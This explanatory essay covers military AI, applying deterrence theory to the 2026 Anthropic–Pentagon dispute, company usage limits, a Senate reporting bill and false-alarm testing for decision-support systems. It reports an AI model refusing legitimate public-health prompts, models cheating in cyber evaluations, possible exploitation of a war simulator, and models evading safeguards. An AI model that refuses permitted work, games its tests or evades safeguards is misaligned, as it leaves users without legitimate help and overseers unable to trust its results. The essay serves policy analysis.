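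Because attacks are so rare, false alarms also outnumber real ones by more than most people would expect. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, while real attacks come on one day in a million. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Even if engineers cut false alarms tenfold, about 99 in every 100 alarms would still be false. Such a system is valuable to leaders who can wait and check, but very dangerous if it triggers a reply automatically. This is why resilient command matters so much to the argument. In a study of Soviet–American relations in the 1980s, Hermann reported general agreement among specialists that stability would improve if both countries trusted their command systems to ride out an attack.

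Defence needs an equally careful definition. Schelling noted that plans against surprise attack aim first to protect weapons rather than people. This is because protecting cities may look like preparation for a first strike, whereas protecting submarines, command posts and computer networks helps mainly after the other side has struck. AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in a country's own military networks provides this second kind of protection, though the same AI can also find weaknesses in another country's networks.

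Brodie thought it inconceivable that the victim of an atomic attack wouldn't know who had made it. That is no longer safe to assume with cyberattacks and small drones. Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns, who in 1959 studied how a mischievous third party might provoke a war between two others with an act that was hard to trace. Good attribution would make that harder. It would also make threats of punishment more believable, because the victim would know whom to punish.

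The usual example against machine-speed retaliation is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose satellite system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that procedure required him to pass the warning up, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could allow that kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build one that couldn't. The case shows the value of a delay in which somebody can doubt the machine, though one officer's good judgement doesn't prove that people generally do better than machines.

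Delegated launch removes that delay. Schelling pointed out that even a trusted human subordinate might not make the decision a president or cabinet would have made, because that decision depends so much on who takes part and what they know. An AI system would have the same difficulty, so a rival would have to assume a higher P.

### Who argues for restraint now

Few of today's critics go as far as Brodie. Most want the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, but object to what it has neglected while doing so.

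Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the rules the department removed were overdue for removal, but they object that it deploys models before it can evaluate them. Engineers could test older military AI once because it stayed the same, whereas general-purpose models change constantly, and their bad advice reads as fluently as their good advice. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. They want more evaluation facilities, trained staff and legal capacity to match that pace. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning reliable and controllable AI, one of its four pillars, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it named no responsible office and directed no money to the work. They add that the department missed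 its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its seven leading projects and has not reported their status.

Advocates of restraint also argue that hurried testing may reduce fighting power as well as safety, a point that even a commander who cares only about winning could accept. Operators learn not to trust a system whose failures nobody has studied, and then work around it.

Paul Scharre takes a similar position in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wants militaries to adopt AI faster while keeping humans in control, and he blames the delays on slow purchasing and resistant military cultures rather than ethics rules. His best example of built-in restraint comes from cyber warfare. Stuxnet, a program aimed at Iranian nuclear centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its designers'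 safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, and it spread beyond Ukraine in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. Stuxnet still worked as a weapon with its safeguards, which suggests that some kinds of restraint do little to reduce a weapon's effectiveness.

Fujimoto and Benz ask for more. They want governments to negotiate limits on military AI that threatens public safety, deterrence or the balance of power, and they want AI researchers to help lead the technical work. Their proposals include:

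- agreements on which parts of a military system, such as its code, training data or logs, other countries may inspect;
- limits on the computing power that goes into military AI, if research shows that more computing brings more risk;
- studies of how AI systems belonging to adversaries could cooperate;
- channels for explaining accidents, which governments would set up before they deploy autonomous weapons.

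The second depends on a relationship that Fujimoto and Benz present as a hypothesis. They also accept that it may be too early for a full treaty, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, through which governments share information without agreeing to limits. The model they want to copy has itself weakened, since New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

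One of their examples, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, fits badly with the rest. They describe this proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues as a prominent form of AI arms control. Under it, states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, which might deter such a bid. But a state that expects sabotage while it is still only building AI has less reason to feel safe, and in Schelling's game that fear can lead a player to strike first.

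### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

Among possible limits on military AI, governments have come closest to agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that they would keep humans involved in, and in control of, all actions critical to informing and carrying out that decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision.

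The first promise is broader, because "informing" a decision can include the warnings and analysis that leaders receive, while the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision itself. A president could honour their statement and still order a strike because of a machine's false report, the mistake that Petrov prevented. Neither promise is a treaty, sets up inspections, or specifies how much time a person must have to think. Both also leave governments free to build AI that finds a rival's missiles for people to attack.

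The gap between deciding and being informed matters in practice. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy that relies on AI to make sense of incoming data as it connects sensors and commanders across the armed forces. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A person's approval is worth little if he doesn't understand what he is approving. Scharre recalls that in 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, with humans "in the loop" both times.

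Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might come to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. Each would distrust the other's officers but fear a fully autonomous enemy force more. As with Schelling's padlock, each state would care how well its enemy's safeguards work.

### Would a rival take advantage?

The main objection is that restraint by one side invites the other to exploit it. Jervis writes that threats and insecurity led to war in 1914, while Britain's policy of conciliation and of respecting the other side's supposed security needs led to war twenty-five years later, though he adds that neither case exactly fits the model it illustrates. In a simulated crisis, opponents likewise exploited an AI model that held back.

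Defenders of restraint reply that they always meant it to accompany deterrence. Jervis, like Schelling, wants states to pair a threat with a promise not to attack a rival that holds back. Restraint makes the promise easier to believe, and a force that can survive an attack and retaliate makes the threat easier to believe.

Under the decision rule, this combination can deter a rival even if restraint somewhat weakens the threat. In the earlier example, the threat's credibility had to exceed 0.36 with S at −8, but only 0.2 with S at 0. Suppose a state gives up its AI for hunting missiles, and the rival's estimate of q falls from 0.4 to 0.25 because the state now has more to lose in a war. If S rises to 0, the weaker threat still deters. If q falls to 0.1, it doesn't, however safe the rival feels. And if the rival never notices the restraint, or doesn't believe it will last, S stays at −8 and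 a q of 0.25 is too low, so giving up the weapon has made war more likely. Restraint therefore depends on verification as well as an assured response.

It also does little about a rival that attacks because it wants something. Jervis found it hard to name a single war that both sides would have called off immediately after it started. He argued that most wars come from conflicts over territory, dominance and ideology, and he thought arms-control theorists had paid too little attention to how each side valued continued peace. A government content with its position may wait even when striking first would bring an advantage, while one that expects to decline may attack for a small advantage. Limits on AI could make the contented government safer, but they would affect the one that expects to decline only if they also changed its view of the future.

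Protecting allies is a further difficulty, because smaller wars may become more tempting when both superpowers' nuclear forces are safe. Jervis quotes Gray's conclusion that the United States "cannot afford the crisis stability that precludes first use" of its strategic nuclear weapons. Jervis answers that nobody can be sure of keeping a war small. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 aircraft against Moscow's wishes, which convinced President Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to continue.

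This example is awkward for people who want AI to prevent accidents, because the loss of control made Kennedy cautious. Jervis accepts that leaders might start more crises if they came to think of them as safe. But he doubts that anyone could make large military organisations that reliable, and a state can defend its allies with conventional forces, without depending on the risk of accidents. Jervis says a state with many commitments must do so if it wants crisis stability. A supporter of restraint could therefore want AI that helps sink an invasion fleet but refuse AI that helps find the invader's nuclear missiles.

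## What AI developers allow militaries to do with their models

The companies that make general-purpose models also allow some military uses and not others, but they draw the line elsewhere. Anthropic, which has had the most public quarrel with the Pentagon over limits, let it use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It refused only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The other large American developers also sell to the military and have argued less about how it uses their models.

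This is a third view of what military AI is for. Like Gray, its supporters want their own side to be stronger than its rivals. They also want some limits, mainly to protect citizens and prevent accidents, and only incidentally to reassure an enemy.

### Amodei's case for arming democracies

In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of advanced chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain clear military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than competing with a stronger opponent.

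Gray hoped for something similar from American superiority, but Amodei's plan offers a rival more, because the promised benefits would raise S, the value of refraining. The plan is also partly compellence, since the rival would have to give up a competition it has already begun.

Amodei has kept this position during the dispute. On the eve of the Pentagon's deadline in February 2026, he wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He added that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

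Dario Amodei opposes uses of AI that would make democracies more like their opponents. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, treats domestic mass surveillance as plainly illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, because they could help defend a democracy but could also let a leader use force against citizens without needing soldiers who might refuse. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government later included this essay in the official record of its reasons for acting against Anthropic.

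Anthropic had different reasons for its refusals on surveillance and weapons. It told the Pentagon that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake might cause. Better models could remove the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance.

### From negotiation to blacklist

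American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. That July, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's security agency had already cleared the company for classified projects after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, the terms limited the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

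The dispute began in the autumn, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its own staff. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The January 2026 strategy then extended this demand to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

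Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that its product was essential.

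On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

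### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the results relate.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
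| Ruling | 27 August 2026: Judge Rita Lin found the designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: the judges upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks this designation | The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

The government's reasons under both laws came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By the summer the government had largely dropped this claim. Anthropic hands over a fixed model, which it cannot then access, alter or shut down. Lin concluded that the government's remaining complaint was that it did not trust Anthropic, chiefly because the company had criticised it in the press. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

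The majority in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused on the training stage. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that it would add more. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. They didn't require a bad motive, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

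The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are set by contract, while the appeals court was worried about behaviour that comes from training. The risk it described is real, because a model can refuse a legitimate task. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so a new restriction would cause problems in the field only if those tests missed it.

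On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no broad legal question to settle, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by the start of December 2026, and the designation under the second law remained in force.

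### Who should decide?

The department's best argument is that an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. A supplier's executives therefore shouldn't be able to rule out lawful uses. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being disloyal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, puts the point in terms of planning. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they have bought.

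The uncertainty would be worst where the terms are vague. Suppose fifty drones approach a base at night and the crew wants software to pick targets faster than people can. One officer might call this a fully autonomous weapon, while another might say a person approved it by switching it on. Michael says that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to phone the company in real time for an exception. A phone call would be too slow for the crew in this example. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions.

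The possibility that a supplier will refuse the military use of its model could weaken deterrence as well as defence. Suppose a rival feels safe, so that a threat deters it if the threat's credibility, q, is above 0.2, and that q is 0.25. If the rival thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a supplier's refusal would stop the threat from being carried out, q falls to about 0.19 and the threat no longer deters. For now this danger is remote, because the United States can carry out most of its threats without any language model. It would become serious if commanders came to depend on one company's product for tasks they could no longer do themselves.

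Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to supply something is different from a veto. The department could buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. He also accepted that the government makes military decisions, and said his company had never objected to a particular operation. The department disputes the second claim because an Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in one operation. But the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to it.

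The developer may also know things about the model that the buyer doesn't, and it can state the model's limits without taking control of how the military uses it. This argument supports Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which was about reliability, but does little to support its objection to surveillance, which was a political judgement about law and values. That judgement is easier to defend as a private company's freedom to choose its customers than as technical expertise.

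Anthropic and the department may not have disagreed much about what the military should do next. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If so, keeping or dropping Anthropic's limits would have had little immediate effect, and the two sides were arguing about who would decide if the department changed its mind.

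By November the department was describing a wider disagreement. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the department's supply chain besides weapons developers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had held out over only two uses, so Michael may have had the stricter commercial terms in mind. His objection would be strong if the department's own terms were that strict.

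### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned military use until January 2024, when it replaced the ban with narrower rules against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. In February 2026 it agreed to put a military version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for unclassified work. It announced a separate agreement covering classified systems just as Anthropic's talks collapsed.

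OpenAI says that agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two restrictions are almost the same as Anthropic's. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and rules out independent control of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. OpenAI also relies on running the models in the cloud, keeping its own safety software in place, and involving its staff who have security clearances. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called the "safety layer" in this arrangement "safety theater".

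Anthropic and OpenAI named similar dangers, but Anthropic wanted its own judgement written into the contract, while OpenAI largely accepted the government's. OpenAI's approach gave the department what it had asked for and still let the company say it had limits. Those limits may even be easier to enforce than Anthropic's if OpenAI's staff can see how the department uses the system. But they would do little to prevent a use that the department's lawyers considered legal and OpenAI did not.

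Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a more general account of its thinking, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). None of the senior national security figures interviewed for the paper felt able to predict how AI would change relations between states. The paper presents AI laboratories mainly as a source of information, like the nuclear scientists whose technical advice helped governments understand deterrence during the Cold War. For example, it suggests measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly the country could redirect its computers to national use in an emergency.

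A small improvement in a model might bring a sudden military advantage. Some plans contain a trap, a move that looks good at first and turns bad several steps later. If the move turns bad after twelve steps, a system that can reliably plan only ten steps ahead will fall for it, and one that can plan thirteen will not. A side that could plan further ahead than its opponent might therefore gain a whole class of deceptions at once. Someone building AI to win a war would want that advantage, and the opponent would have good reason to fear it.

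Google changed its position most openly. After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, it published principles in 2018 that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both pledges. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The executives who announced the change justified it by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI. Amodei makes the same argument but keeps two limits.

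xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, seems to have asked for least. It reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. SpaceX, which took over xAI that month, was one of eight companies that signed agreements with the department in May. The others included OpenAI and Google. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that all eight agreed to supply their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

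### Would a rival feel safer?

Company limits are a weak form of credible restraint. Anthropic's would barely reassure a rival even if everyone followed them. A Chinese general has no reason to care about the limit on using Claude to watch Americans. The limit on autonomous weapons matters more to him because it might prevent an accidental attack. But Anthropic's terms left the Pentagon free to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and the military used it to rank targets in the Iran campaign. Neither limit would stop a person from using Claude to search for mobile missile launchers, the use that would most lower S for a nuclear-armed rival.

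A rival government couldn't check whether customers obey Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, so it would have to trust an American company's promise. Anthropic can hardly check either. Claude Gov has software that scores prompts for risk, but the company can't see the prompts or the scores, and the software can't block anything.

The limits also bind only the supplier, not the government. Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without them, and when it still refused, he turned to its competitors. Suppose eight suppliers decide independently whether to permit some use, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.8⁸, about 17 per cent, so the government has an 83 per cent chance of finding one that agrees. A rival country that knew each company's policy would still expect the government to get what it wanted.

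Restrictions trained into a model would be harder to remove than a clause in a contract, so a rival would have more reason to trust them if it could somehow inspect them. But the appeals court treated trained restrictions as the risk, so the more firmly a developer fixes a limit in its model, the stronger the government's case for excluding that model. A state that wanted the limit would have to ask for it, which would make the restraint the state's policy rather than the developer's.

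Limits on use don't address the fear of falling behind either. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that trails in AI and must choose between waiting and attacking the leader's AI programme. The trailing country loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but an attack may look better if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. A promise about how the Pentagon uses today's Claude doesn't help that country predict what the next model will be able to do.

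### What company limits can still do

Company limits can still reduce accidents, whatever a rival believes about them. If a developer is right that its model will sometimes pick the wrong target, refusing to let it control a weapon removes one way for a war to start or grow by mistake. In Schelling's game this lowers P, the chance that a side attacks when it shouldn't. The benefit lasts only if any model the military uses instead is no worse. A less reliable model from a less careful supplier might leave everyone in more danger.

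A developer's refusal can also delay a new military use for some months, even when other suppliers are willing, because replacing a model on classified systems is slow. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and it was still using the model to support the bombing of Iran at the end of that month, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Such a delay gives legislators and courts time to act, though an enemy can also take advantage of it.

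A public refusal also makes officials explain themselves. Parnell's statement about surveillance and autonomous weapons isn't binding, but it gives Congress and the press a standard to hold the department to. The case also drew public support for Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

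The employees' brief matters because the calculation with eight suppliers assumed that each decides alone. If the few companies with the best models all refused the same use, the government would have to accept a worse model, build its own or compel one of them. Anthropic has shown that refusing doesn't have to ruin a large company. It told the appeals court that it stood to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, yet its shares began trading in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. But so far its competitors have signed agreements instead of refusing too.

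### The Senate bill of October 2026

Legislation could bind the government in a way that a supplier cannot. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, an 18-page bill about the companies that sell advanced AI to the Pentagon. Vincent gives its main terms. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. These companies would have to disclose:

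- who has access to their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and to the training itself;
- suspected theft, sabotage or unauthorised access;
- cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting.

They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour in a model.

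The bill's sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was moving to deploy very powerful AI without common-sense guardrails, while Banks wanted to stop insiders and adversaries from stealing American technology. People who want to use AI to win wars could support the bill as easily as those who want restraint, because neither group wants a model that doesn't follow orders.

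The reporting rules would not prohibit any military use, so they wouldn't settle the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They might prevent some accidents by requiring suppliers to tell the Pentagon about failures they would prefer to keep quiet. But because the reports would go only from the companies to the Pentagon, neither developers nor foreign governments assessing the threat would learn anything new about how the military was using the models.

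## What each aim demands of a system and how it would be tested

A rule that makes suppliers report failures is useful only if the buyer has decided what counts as a failure, and that depends on what the system is for. Suppose a regional military command buys a decision-support system that runs on a general-purpose model. It combines reports from radars, satellites and intelligence officers, warns of possible attacks, and gives the commander a ranked list of responses. American forces used similar software in the war with Iran to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and assemble strike plans, according to CNAS (2026).

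One office in the command wants the system to help win a war, and another wants it to help prevent one. Before the purchase, each office writes a specification of what the system must do and how testers will check that it does.

### Two specifications for one system

The warfighting office first measures speed, the time from a sensor detecting something to a weapon hitting it. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and its planners expect AI to shorten this "sensor to shooter cycle" and speed up operations, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The office also measures how many targets the system processes in an hour, how often commanders win simulated wars with its help, and how much worse it performs when the enemy jams radio signals.

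*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a system used in Ukraine that copes with jamming. An operator flies a drone towards its target by remote control, then hands control to a computer-vision model before the drone comes within range of Russian jammers. The model follows the target's pixels in the camera image and steers without a radio link. Success is easy to measure, because the drone either hits its target or misses it.

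The deterrence office wants few false alarms, consistent answers, quick recovery after accidents, obedience to limits, and behaviour that a rival can predict. These are harder to test. For consistency, testers could describe the same ship movements in twenty ways and count how often the recommended response changes. For recovery, they could enter a false report of a missile launch, correct it ten minutes later, and time how long the advice stays more aggressive than it was before the report. For predictability, officers playing the rival could study the system's past recommendations and guess the next one.

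| Property | Warfighting specification | Deterrence specification | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Finds the right targets | Reads the rival's actions correctly | Both need it |
| Security | The enemy can't steal, alter or mislead it | Nor can a third party use it to provoke a war | Both need it |
| Robustness | Keeps working under jamming | Doesn't mistake jamming or a broken sensor for an attack | Both need it |
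| Obedience to limits | Attacks only what the commander has authorised | Never crosses a line the state has promised to respect | Both need it |
| Consistency | Officers can rely on its answers | Small changes in wording don't turn caution into attack | Both need it |
| Speed | Shortest time from detection to strike | Enough time for people to check a warning | Conflict |
| Targets processed | As many as possible | Leaves the rival's retaliatory forces alone | Conflict |
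| Success in simulation | Highest share of wars won | Fewest crises that end in war or surrender | Conflict |
| False alarms | Accepts some in order to miss fewer attacks | As few as possible | Conflict, depending on what follows a warning |
| Predictability | The enemy can't guess the next move | The rival can tell what the system won't do | Partial conflict |
| Recovery after accidents | Returns to the fight quickly | Withdraws bad advice quickly and keeps a record that explains it | Partial conflict |

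The properties in the top rows come close to the assurance pillar of the June 2026 presidential memorandum, which also covers robustness and protection from unauthorised interference (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). These properties are hard to achieve in war. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), a report from an American policy group, warns that a targeting algorithm can fail without notice in surroundings that differ from its training data, and will report the same confidence when it is wrong. Adversaries will also try to cause such failures by corrupting data or deceiving sensors. A failure could lead a commander who wants to win a war to bomb an empty field, or one who wants to avoid war to mistake an exercise for an invasion.

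The conflict over simulation arises because a win rate does not measure how often crises become wars. Suppose that with one system, 30 of every 100 simulated crises turn into wars, and the commander wins 80 per cent of those wars. With a second system, only 10 turn into wars, and the commander wins 60 per cent. A test of win rate favours the first system, although it leads to more wars and to six defeats rather than four. The deterrence office would still have to find out how the second system avoided the other wars, because a system can keep the peace by recommending surrender. Both offices would also need to check that wins were real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat, and a model might similarly "win" a war by exploiting a fault in the simulator.

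The two offices could settle part of their disagreement over predictability. To feel safer, a rival needs to know that the system will not recommend a strike on the rival's nuclear command posts during a border dispute. It doesn't need to know which road a supply convoy will take or when an air raid will begin. The command can therefore make its limits public while keeping its tactics secret. This stops working when publishing a limit gives an enemy a military advantage, since the enemy can hide weapons wherever it knows the system won't attack.

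### Two detectors

A hypothetical example shows how false alarms create the conflict. Suppose the command's sensors produce a million alerts, of which 100 are real attacks. The command can choose between two detectors to decide which alerts deserve a warning. The sensitive detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but also gives a warning for 1 per cent of harmless alerts. The cautious detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and gives a warning for 0.01 per cent of harmless alerts.

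| Out of a million alerts | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 99 | 90 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 10 |
| False warnings | 9,999 | About 100 |
| Chance that a warning is right | About 1% | About 47% |

Only about 1 per cent of the sensitive detector's warnings are correct, because it gives almost 10,000 false warnings along with 99 correct ones. About 47 per cent of the cautious detector's warnings are correct. Both detectors could use the same model. Grossman and Goldman explain that a model usually produces a score, and the system around it acts when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers could make a detector more cautious by raising that threshold, without retraining the model.

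For both the warfighting office and the deterrence office, the better detector depends on what happens after a warning. A single missed attack could destroy an airfield, and the sensitive detector catches 9 more attacks than the cautious one, but it also gives about 9,900 more false warnings. It is worth having if missing an attack is at least 1,100 times as bad as responding to a false warning.

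If a warning only makes an operator point a second radar at the sky for five minutes, the extra false warnings take about 825 hours of work, which both offices would gladly accept to catch nine more attacks. If each warning fires an interceptor, the sensitive detector wastes 9,999 of them, and even the warfighting office would reject it for fear of running out. If a warning automatically launches a retaliatory strike, neither detector is acceptable, because even the cautious one would start about 100 wars by mistake.

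The command could also use both detectors in turn. The sensitive one would pick out suspicious alerts, and the cautious one would check them using different sensors. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 89 of the 100 attacks and give about one false warning, so about 99 per cent of warnings would be correct. That is a far higher share than with the cautious detector alone, and only one more attack would be missed. But two satellites of the same design might both register the same reflection as a missile, in which case the second check would add little. The check also takes time, which again conflicts with the need for speed.

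The false-alarm rate is the easier of the two error rates to test, because nearly all alerts on ordinary days are harmless. If testers see no false warning in n independent alerts, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 alerts without an error. The rate may be higher in a crisis, when the rival is jamming radars and moving troops. Testers have to measure the detection rate on simulated attacks, because real ones are rare. A system may catch 99 per cent of these only because the simulated enemy used tricks the engineers had already thought of.

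### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. Weapons must also go through verification and validation, which check that they meet their specifications and do their intended job. Realistic testing follows, during development and in operational conditions.

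Both offices have reason to like these requirements, because realistic tests may reveal that a weapon fails under jamming, and human judgement gives someone the chance to question a warning. But the word "appropriate" leaves open whether an officer must approve every target or only switch the system on.

The directive does not cover the command's new system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. They think such software has escaped attention because people wrongly presume that it keeps humans in charge. That presumption is weakest when there are many targets. Claude reportedly ranked roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers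 can work at once, so each target may have received more than 86 seconds of attention, but the rate shows why the specification should include the time a person has for each recommendation.

Military AI may also be moving from advice toward autonomy. According to the targeting doctrine NDTV describes, a human has initiated each action until now. The planners foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and write that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. They acknowledge serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but do not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that humans are always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the planners were describing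 the future.

Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. ARI argues that people who watch a fast machine under time pressure tend to trust it too much and approve whatever it does. The warfighting office may accept this when missiles are seconds away, but the deterrence office has to ask whether the person could realistically have said no. Tan (2026) also writes, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions instead of starting again.

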